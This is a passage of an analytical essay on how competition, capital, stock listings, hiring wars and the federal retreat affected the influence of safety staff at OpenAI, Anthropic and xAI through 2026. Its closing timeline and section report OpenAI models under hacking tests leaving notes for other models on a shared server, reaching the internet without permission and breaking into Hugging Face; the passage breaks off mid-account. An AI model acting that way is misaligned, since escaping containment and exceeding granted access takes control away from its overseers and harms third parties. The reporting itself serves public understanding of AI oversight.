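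The trust may be weaker than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree, and that it looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. If so, its protection for safety staff depends on the founders and the employees, who include the safety staff themselves. Anthropic created a class of shares that lets employees vote on certain limited matters, a form of influence that would not appear on an organisation chart.

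| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Since October 2025, under a nonprofit's control | Yes | Dropped by May 2024 |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board | The trust elects four, the general vote three | The owners |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance public purpose, people affected and shareholders | No special duty known |
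| Main check on management | A committee that can halt a release | A trust that can remove the directors it elects | None known |
| Who can enforce the public purpose | Two attorneys general, as well as shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody |

OpenAI has the strictest written duty of the three companies and also the best-documented record of closing safety teams. Legal form evidently does not determine how much day-to-day influence safety staff have.

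### The listings of 2026

Stock market listings pressure companies differently from private funding rounds, because thousands of investors can react to every quarterly result. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June. Anthropic passed that in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had also filed by June, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which puts its listing in 2027.

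Companies in other industries have tended to cut safety when money ran low, but Anthropic had ample cash in 2026. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, which included a private sale to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies. Its contracts required payments of about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September.

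Anthropic needed to grow very quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that it had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power over many years, while its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. In the same quarter, $5 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The shortage of computing capacity made it more expensive to set chips aside for safety research.

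On the other hand, once a company is listed, its share price shows the cost of an accident immediately. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, a fall of just over 0.2% in the share price would cost its shareholders $2 billion, about the loss needed to justify the three-week delay in the earlier example. An executive who owns shares has a personal reason to care about that. But the price could fall just as easily after a delayed launch, so a listing raises the stakes of both launching and delaying, and does not clearly favour the safety team.

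Investors have tolerated some costly restraint. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could put off other customers. Three months later investors gave the company $65 billion. The dispute was about how customers may use the models, not how long safety staff may test them, but it shows that investors will fund a company that accepts a commercial loss on principle. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 while it was preparing to go public.

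### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States can be liable to buyers if its registration statement misstates or omits something important. Its lawyers therefore need to know what safety tests have found, which makes them allies of the safety staff. A manager who privately ignores a worrying result takes a greater risk if the company has told investors that no such result exists.

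Anthropic's filing devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. The company warned that its models perform a growing share of its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine this work, and that its ability to measure their alignment could decline. It also doubted that insurers could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan was probably comparing the filing with an ordinary prospectus, and Mowshowitz with the stronger statements Anthropic's leaders have made elsewhere.

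The most informative passage concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can meet this threshold if it observes or expects AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the passage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
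|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and that it has not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It admits that it has missed such an acceleration in the past, and says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, the independent testing group, publishes its review of Anthropic's August risk report and says the public version understated the acceleration |
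| 9 November | Anthropic's safety report on its new model, Mythos 5.2, says the model itself does not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |
| 18 November | The registration statement takes effect and Anthropic prices its shares |

The last two statements about the threshold are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. But the change from October to November was large, and the listing may have contributed to it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where one would expect the disclosure to appear if the safety framework alone had prompted it. A company worried about its liability to investors would put the disclosure in the filing.

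METR's review is another possible explanation, because Anthropic knew that the outside group was about to publish a less reassuring account. METR had seen the unredacted August report and calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic may also have received new evidence. The dates fit all three explanations, and all three could be true.

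The disclosure was also not necessarily bad for the share price. Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who accepts that plan could treat the disclosure as good news, so it is weaker evidence of safety staff's influence than a disclosure that clearly hurt the company would be.

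Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to some work its safety staff would want. It plans to record critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment systematically. The framework also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It priced its shares eight days later.

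## Did the contest for researchers help or hurt safety staff?

AI companies spent part of the money they raised on hiring one another's researchers, and in mid-2025 this contest became a public bidding war. It could have both helped and hurt safety teams. A company has a reason to listen to its safety researchers if it expects them to leave when ignored. But rivals can hire them away, and high pay for capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, can tempt those who stay to switch to it.

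### What a threat to leave is worth

In the earlier example, three more weeks of testing cost $20 million. Suppose the federal retreat has lowered the value of those tests to $18 million, so the company would refuse them. Now suppose refusing would also raise the chance of losing a key researcher by ten percentage points, and losing the researcher would cost the company $50 million. Refusing then has a further expected cost of $5 million, which raises the value of agreeing to $23 million, so the company does better to agree. The researcher's scarcity has made up for the weaker regulatory threat, but only while the researcher still works there. After a resignation, the company has already suffered the loss, so it can no longer avoid it by granting the tests.

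Researchers seem to have used this kind of power in 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

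If the employees are right, the contest for researchers also increased the threat of regulation, because it made a leading company less willing to fight state laws. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This supports the employees' account, since the source had no obvious reason to flatter them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's positions came from what it saw in its own technology. Executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI and had begun to see some regulation as inevitable, so OpenAI might have changed its position anyway.

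These decisions concerned lobbying, not tests or releases, and the elite researchers who influenced them often worked mainly on something other than safety. Safety staff gain from that elite's power only if capability researchers share their concerns, as some do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at how AI companies were handling the risks, had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Fortune (2026) reported that two leaders of Anthropic's safety research, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while still employed there. Few employers would tolerate that from people they could easily replace, though being free to speak does not mean that staff can change a company's decisions.

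A company will accept only so much, even from scarce staff. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the firings as a signal of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate, while the company said the issue was a breach of trust.

### The bidding war of 2025

Most of the famous pay figures from 2025 describe offers, not signed contracts. In June, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as $100 million and even more in annual pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* reports that the officer, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that Altman was "being dishonest" by suggesting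 that Meta made such offers to everyone, and that Altman was countering Meta's offers.

Both men were competing for the same people, so neither is a neutral source. The technology writer Siegler noted that Bosworth disputed the signing bonuses but did not rule out total packages of that size for a few people. The Wall Street Journal, which Siegler quotes, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had offered some people packages of $100 million. Fortune (2025) put the reported maximum at more than $300 million over four years.

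A better-supported figure is the $200 million over several years that Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models. It comes from a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, not from a published contract. A Meta spokesperson said the press had misrepresented the company's pay packages. Pang worked on building models rather than testing them for danger.

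By the end of June, Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers, so Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, judged Altman's remark about his best people at least partly wrong. The Next Web counts at least seven who went to Meta that year. Seven people is a small loss for a company of about 3,000, but OpenAI responded by announcing bonuses for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its staff, on the eve of GPT-5's launch in August 2025, according to NDTV. Top researchers were to receive several million dollars each, and engineers hundreds of thousands.

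OpenAI's bonuses went to people in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Meta's pursuit of capability researchers therefore raised the pay of at least some safety staff at OpenAI, which is their clearest known benefit from the bidding war. But OpenAI paid the bonus quarterly over two years. Someone who resigned after six months would presumably lose three quarters of it, which makes a threat to resign less believable. Another Fortune article (2025) reports that companies also used strict noncompete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time. A company can therefore pay its safety staff more and have less reason to fear that they will leave.

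TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match Meta's salaries. This may show that people joined Anthropic for its mission, but the company's valuation was rising so fast that employees who held its shares may have done better financially than some who accepted Meta's offers. Amodei has worried about new recruits coming for the money, according to a source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

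### Where researchers went

Two firms have published figures on who stays and who leaves. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at each company after two years. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's later figures on engineers hired for each one lost. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the results.

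| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Zeki's and SignalFire's hiring ratios rank the companies in the same order, but Anthropic's ratio is eight times higher in Zeki's data. Zeki left out managers and non-technical staff, and the two firms probably defined technical jobs differently. Anthropic's rank is therefore more reliable than either ratio as evidence of how strongly it attracted researchers.

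SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire expected some of this, because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. The data cover 2023 and 2024 and came out in May 2025, before Meta's offers became public. Engineers were already moving to Anthropic before the bidding war, and mostly before the federal retreat, so neither can have started the shift.

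Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules in 2025, which reportedly made it harder to release studies that exposed weaknesses in its products. Such rules would affect safety researchers more than most, since finding weaknesses is a large part of their work.

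None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees. If safety staff were the most eager to join Anthropic, the overall ratios understate their movement, but the ratios don't show whether they were.

### Safety staff who changed jobs

The evidence on safety staff comes mainly from individual careers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work. Schulman left after about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Obsolete. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines after resigning in November 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 by August 2024, but he did not tell Goldman where most of those who left had gone.

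Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from a safety team at Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025 at a base salary of up to $555,000, and Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Scandinaro would take the job (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

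OpenAI evidently wanted an experienced safety leader enough to recruit one from its closest rival. Federal pressure is unlikely to have been the reason, because the hire came at the height of the federal retreat, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. California's SB 53 might have been, since it took effect just after OpenAI advertised the post. OpenAI had also recently rated one of its coding models as a high cybersecurity risk, so it had practical reasons to fill the role whatever the law required.

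Scandinaro's salary is a poor measure of his or her authority. It is far smaller than Pang's reported package, but the two figures are not comparable because base pay leaves out shares and bonuses. The role was also advisory, so even a much higher salary would not have given Scandinaro the power to stop a release. Turnover in the post is better evidence. OpenAI had reassigned an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). A later head stepped down in the spring of 2025, about nine months before the advertisement. Scandinaro then held the post for about five months. A company that cannot keep a senior job filled may still value the work, but a new head needs time to learn which managers to persuade and which warnings to take seriously.

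Madry, Weng and Scandinaro all moved from leading safety work towards research on frontier capabilities. Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI, according to Axios, to work on self-improving AI, which is also Scandinaro's new subject. This is weak evidence that safety teams are losing people to capability work, because it covers only three careers and some of the new jobs, including Madry's, still involved some safety work. But data on departures would not include Madry's and Scandinaro's moves, since both changed jobs without leaving OpenAI.

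### Counting the people who leave

One company can gain safety staff when another loses them. Suppose three companies each employ 20 safety staff, and 12 people leave company A for company B. Suppose each employee also has a 5% chance of noticing a particular dangerous flaw in their own company's next model, independently of colleagues. The chance that at least one of n employees notices it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

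| Company | Safety staff before | Safety staff after | Chance of noticing the flaw before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 64% | 34% |
| B | 20 | 32 | 64% | 81% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 64% | 64% |
| Total staff, or average chance | 60 | 60 | 64% | 59% |

A lost 60% of its safety staff, but the industry still employed 60 people. Even so, the move did some harm. B gained 16 percentage points while A lost 30, because an extra researcher helps less where many are already working. So if safety-minded researchers gather at Anthropic, the industry can become less safe even if none of them leave it. The harm would be smaller if other companies copied B's methods, and greater if A built the most dangerous model.

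A safety team can grow and still become a smaller part of its company. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year, according to Zeki. At that rate, a safety team of 30 would need to add 29 people within a year to keep its share of the technical workforce. If it hired only 15, it could report a 50% increase even though its share had fallen.

Public records also omit researchers who turned down a safety job because the company ignored its safety staff, although resignations for the same reason may make the news. A company with a poor reputation could therefore have few safety resignations because the people most likely to resign never joined. Conversely, Anthropic's retention may be high partly because it attracts people who already agree with its approach.

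People also leave for several reasons at once. Researchers told Axios that besides money, they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their own technical approach. Some wanted shares before a stock market listing, and some feared that AI would soon automate their work and end their bargaining power. A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may have all of these motives, and might have moved even if OpenAI had given the safety team everything it asked for.

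A more reliable study would follow individual safety researchers from job to job, including moves within a company. Zeki already tracks people this way and could add a category for safety work. Counting the offers that candidates refused would still require the companies' own records.

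## Did safety staff lose ground before the federal retreat?

Engineers were already moving from OpenAI to Anthropic before the federal retreat, and several of the best-known setbacks for OpenAI's safety staff came before Trump's election in November 2024. The election could have affected these earlier decisions only if the people making them expected the result. The order of events is one of the few ways outsiders can test the claim that the federal retreat weakened safety teams.

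### How timing analysis works

A timing analysis would estimate the effect of the federal retreat by comparing the influence of safety staff in the months before and after it began. This method assumes that nothing else relevant changed in those months. That assumption fails for January 2025, when the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the announcement of Stargate came within a day of the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI.

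The analyst should also check for a pre-trend, meaning a decline that began before the revocation. Suppose safety staff could get 30 days of testing before a typical launch in January 2024, 20 days in January 2025 and 10 days in January 2026. Staff lost ten days in the year before the revocation and another ten in the year after, so the revocation may have added nothing. If the last figure were 4 days, staff would have lost 16 days in the second year, and the federal retreat could explain the six extra days. A pre-trend therefore shows that something else was already reducing testing time, but the retreat could still have added to the loss.

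Outsiders have no such monthly figures for OpenAI. They have a series of reported events, most of them from 2024.

### The chips promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. The team got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

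OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years was so vague that a breach would have been hard to prove. One source told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI never said whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year with most of the chips in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had when it made it. If the company's total then grew fivefold, that 20% would have equalled 4% of the new total.

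OpenAI disbanded the team within days of launching GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The day after the launch, it announced that Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was leaving. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He dated this change to "the past years" and had long disagreed with the company's leaders, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other teams.

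The exact date of Superalignment's closure is uncertain. In May 2024, OpenAI told Axios that it had begun merging the team into its other research "weeks ago". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported different timing from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to its report, Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close. That report alone would put the closure just before Trump took office, but the news reports of May 2024 are better evidence because journalists wrote them at the time.

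The closure may not have been a loss. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical but saw a case for the merger. According to Axios, Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams by then, so such reorganisations were common before the federal retreat. Superalignment's failure to get the computing power it requested is stronger evidence of weak influence, because the request was specific and was refused.

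### The effect of the board dispute

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff rebelled, and Altman was back as chief executive five days later. Five of Kahn's sources said Superalignment found it harder to get chips after that. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, lost his board seat and never returned to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing in the company to win an argument over computing power.

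Another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true if the board dispute made an existing shortage worse. Blaming the dispute for the whole shortage would then be the same mistake as blaming the election, because the shortage began before either event.

The dispute also changed who safety staff could appeal to. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that three directors focused on the safety of very powerful AI lost their seats. He had already begun to doubt the company, but said the dispute "sealed the deal". Campbell testified that the new directors lacked similar safety experience. Natasha McCauley, a former director, told the court that the old board had doubted that it could trust what Altman said. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former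 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

These witnesses helped Musk's side, but KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle how the dispute affected safety staff. An outside law firm hired by the new board had found a breakdown of trust, but nothing that required Altman's removal.

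Regulation is a poor explanation for this loss of influence, because the threat of federal regulation was growing when the board fired Altman. Biden had signed his AI order less than three weeks earlier. Competition and capital do not fully explain it either, because a struggle over trust and control can weaken the losing side at any company. Commercial pressure may still have contributed. Campbell said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products during her years there, and such a shift could have helped turn directors and executives against each other. Commercial pressure would then have weakened the safety staff indirectly, by contributing to the board dispute.

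### Two hurried launches

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the work into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week was enough to finish them but added, "This (was) just not the best way to do it." A company spokesperson denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

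The Preparedness team had some influence. In April it got company leaders to agree that OpenAI would release an earlier, already tested version of the model if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests for weeks and hired human evaluators in several cities. These preparations reduced the harm from the short deadline but did not extend it.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gives a harsher account of the GPT-4o launch. Its source said the safety teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference. This is unusually good evidence of a loss of influence,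 because the same executive had granted similar requests before. However, it rests on one anonymous source, and OpenAI said that only its safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

The source also said a researcher later found that GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's limit on how persuasive a model could be. The company blamed a flaw in the later tests and stood by its original rating of medium risk.

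In September 2024, while OpenAI was raising money, Altman pushed for a quick launch of the reasoning model o1 to show investors that the company was still ahead, according to a source cited by Kahn and colleagues. Some employees thought o1 was not safe enough, and Altman overruled teams that considered it unready. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the company had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely.

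Biden's executive order on AI was in force when OpenAI launched each model, and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models. The safety teams still did not get an extra week for testing. The federal government may have had little effect on OpenAI's schedule even before it withdrew. If so, its withdrawal could not have reduced testing time by much.

### Departures and the end of AGI Readiness

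By Kokotajlo's count, the number of safety researchers had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. He said those who left had not coordinated their exits, and described people "individually giving up". Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

OpenAI was also growing quickly, from fewer than 800 staff in November 2023 to almost 1,800 by October 2024, Kahn and colleagues report. If all 30 safety researchers were there in November 2023, their share of the workforce fell from nearly 4% to about 0.9%. Even if none had left, it would have fallen to 1.7%. Many new employees came from sales, product management and other commercial fields. Some existing employees welcomed the departures because they expected fewer conflicts without colleagues they considered too worried about safety.

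Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, concluded that Sutskever and Leike resigned because the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Salib reasoned that if Superalignment had become obsolete, because OpenAI had solved its safety problems or found that its models would never be dangerous, both were talented enough to move to equally prestigious work there on making models more capable. The argument is stronger for Leike than for Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman and so had another reason to leave.

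Miles Brundage's departure that October is harder to interpret. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence and had already told executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He felt the limits on publishing had become too restrictive, although he thought some were reasonable and had helped write them. He praised recent additions to the board and expected OpenAI to invest more in safety, but wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AI with broadly human-level ability.

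OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team as he left. The team's economists moved to the new chief economist, and some projects went to the Mission Alignment team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that Brundage had been "layered", Silicon Valley's term for hiring senior people who take over parts of an early employee's job. OpenAI had hired several political veterans to run its policy work. Fast-growing companies often do this to early employees, so that explanation doesn't involve Washington's retreat or a race with rivals. Campbell could have stayed in another role but left because she saw no place for the work she wanted to do.

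### Did OpenAI expect Trump to win?

The federal retreat could still have caused the events of 2024 if executives expected it and acted early, which economists call anticipation. In the earlier example, the retreat lowered the value of three more weeks of tests from $30 million to $22 million. An executive who gave Trump an even chance of winning would have valued those weeks at $26 million before the election. Half of the retreat's effect would then have come before the election, so comparing the months before and after it would show only the other half.

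The expectation of a federal retreat could most plausibly have reduced safety staff's influence in the autumn of 2024, after the Republican platform had promised in July to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. It is a less plausible explanation for how OpenAI handled GPT-4o, which it launched almost six months before an election whose outcome was uncertain. It can hardly explain why OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips in 2023. No public document shows anyone at OpenAI citing the election as a reason to deny safety staff anything.

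Executives also had to consider California's SB 1047, which was pending for much of 2024 until Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI closed Superalignment and launched GPT-4o and o1 while this binding safety law was still a real possibility. Any protection the threat of regulation gave safety staff was too weak to prevent those setbacks, although they might have been worse without it. OpenAI announced the end of AGI Readiness 24 days after the veto, but the reorganisation had probably begun earlier, because Altman had already announced the Mission Alignment team, which took over some of AGI Readiness's work, in September.

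The prospect of regulation may have made OpenAI less open about danger. Salib noted that companies with dangerous products tend to hide the risks once they might be held accountable, and counted the threat of regulation among the reasons OpenAI might now be doing the same. If so, that threat could take away safety researchers' freedom to publish, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's lobbying and communications staff increasingly controlled what researchers could publish, and the company opposed SB 1047. But it may have restricted publication simply to protect its reputation with customers.

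### Counting setbacks around January 2025

The result of counting events depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The table below lists two types of setback at OpenAI: team closures, and launches that either drew complaints from insiders about rushed safety work or came without a safety report.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o launches after about a week of safety tests | Launch |
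| 17 May 2024 | Superalignment closes | Team |
| 12 September 2024 | o1 launches over staff objections | Launch |
| 23 October 2024 | Brundage announces the end of AGI Readiness | Team |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research launches before its safety report | Launch |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 launches without a safety report | Launch |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 launches after some testers had less than a week | Launch |
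| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes | Team |
| July 2026 | Preparedness loses its separate head; OpenAI denies closing the team | Team, disputed |

These are the numbers of events before and after 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order:

| Window on each side | Teams closed | Hurried launches | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 before, 0 after | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 3 after |
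| 6 months | 1 before, 0 after | 1 before, 3 after | 2 before, 3 after |
| 12 months | 2 before, 0 after | 2 before, 3 after | 4 before, 3 after |

Setbacks tripled after the revocation, from one to three, when counted over three months on either side, but fell slightly when counted over twelve. The tripling is weak evidence because it rests on only four events. If each had been equally likely to fall before or after the revocation, three or more would have come afterwards 31% of the time. The result also depends on which events are counted. Counting only closed teams would make safety staff appear to have done better under Trump, while counting only launches would make them appear to have done worse.

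Small changes to the list also alter the result. AGI Readiness falls inside the three-month window by three days, and some analysts would exclude it because much of its work concerned policy for the whole industry. Without it, the twelve-month count is three on each side. If it stays on the list and every launch that OpenAI reportedly brought forward counts as a setback, o3-mini and GPT-5.2 are added, and the twelve-month count becomes four before and five after. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, both released in early 2025 without safety reports, would raise the later total further. Resignations would add many events to 2024, but Kokotajlo stopped counting in August of that year, and nobody has published a similar count for 2025.

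The drop in closures after 2024 also does not necessarily mean that pressure on safety teams had eased. OpenAI had already closed Superalignment, and by 2025 it had fewer separate safety teams left to close.

The apparent rise in setbacks disappears when the dividing date is moved to the election, which allows for executives who reacted as soon as they knew the result. There were two setbacks in the three months before 5 November 2024 and one in the three months after. With a window of either six or twelve months on each side, there were four before and three after.

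A further check is to repeat the count around a placebo date, when the supposed cause did not occur and there should be no effect. One such date is 20 January 2024, when Biden's order was in force and the election was more than nine months away. The list has no setbacks in the twelve months before that date and four in the twelve months after, a bigger increase than any around the real date.

The board dispute, two months before the placebo date, may explain part of that increase. Changes in what outsiders could see may explain another part. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so and promised to change the terms. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their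 concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they gave. Setbacks in 2023 may therefore have gone unreported. At the trial, for instance, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a safety review.

Repeating the three-month count around the 20th of each month of 2024 reduces the risk that a single placebo date misleads by chance. Setbacks increase by two around the February, March, April and August dates, the same increase as around the revocation. A third of the placebo dates would therefore have seemed as harmful to safety staff as the real one.

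## Why did OpenAI hold back models in 2026 while preparing to go public?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training, slowed its most capable model and cancelled a launch within about ten weeks. The company was preparing to sell shares, and its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web. The hurried launches of 2024 and 2025 fit the view that competition and capital override safety staff whenever a delay would cost money, but these decisions are the hardest for that view to explain.

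| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An OpenAI model in training leaves a note for other models on a shared server |
| 26 May | A model reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | The models' activity crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes hacking tests |
| 11–12 July | Models under test break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses it |
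| Late July | OpenAI divides its Preparedness work among subject leaders |
| Late July to August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its next model, Astra, may have reached the critical threshold for hacking |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had put on hold |
| Early September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
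| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### How the models reached Hugging Face

The attack began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack, mainly a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. It reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but let them fetch software from an internal server that was connected to the internet.

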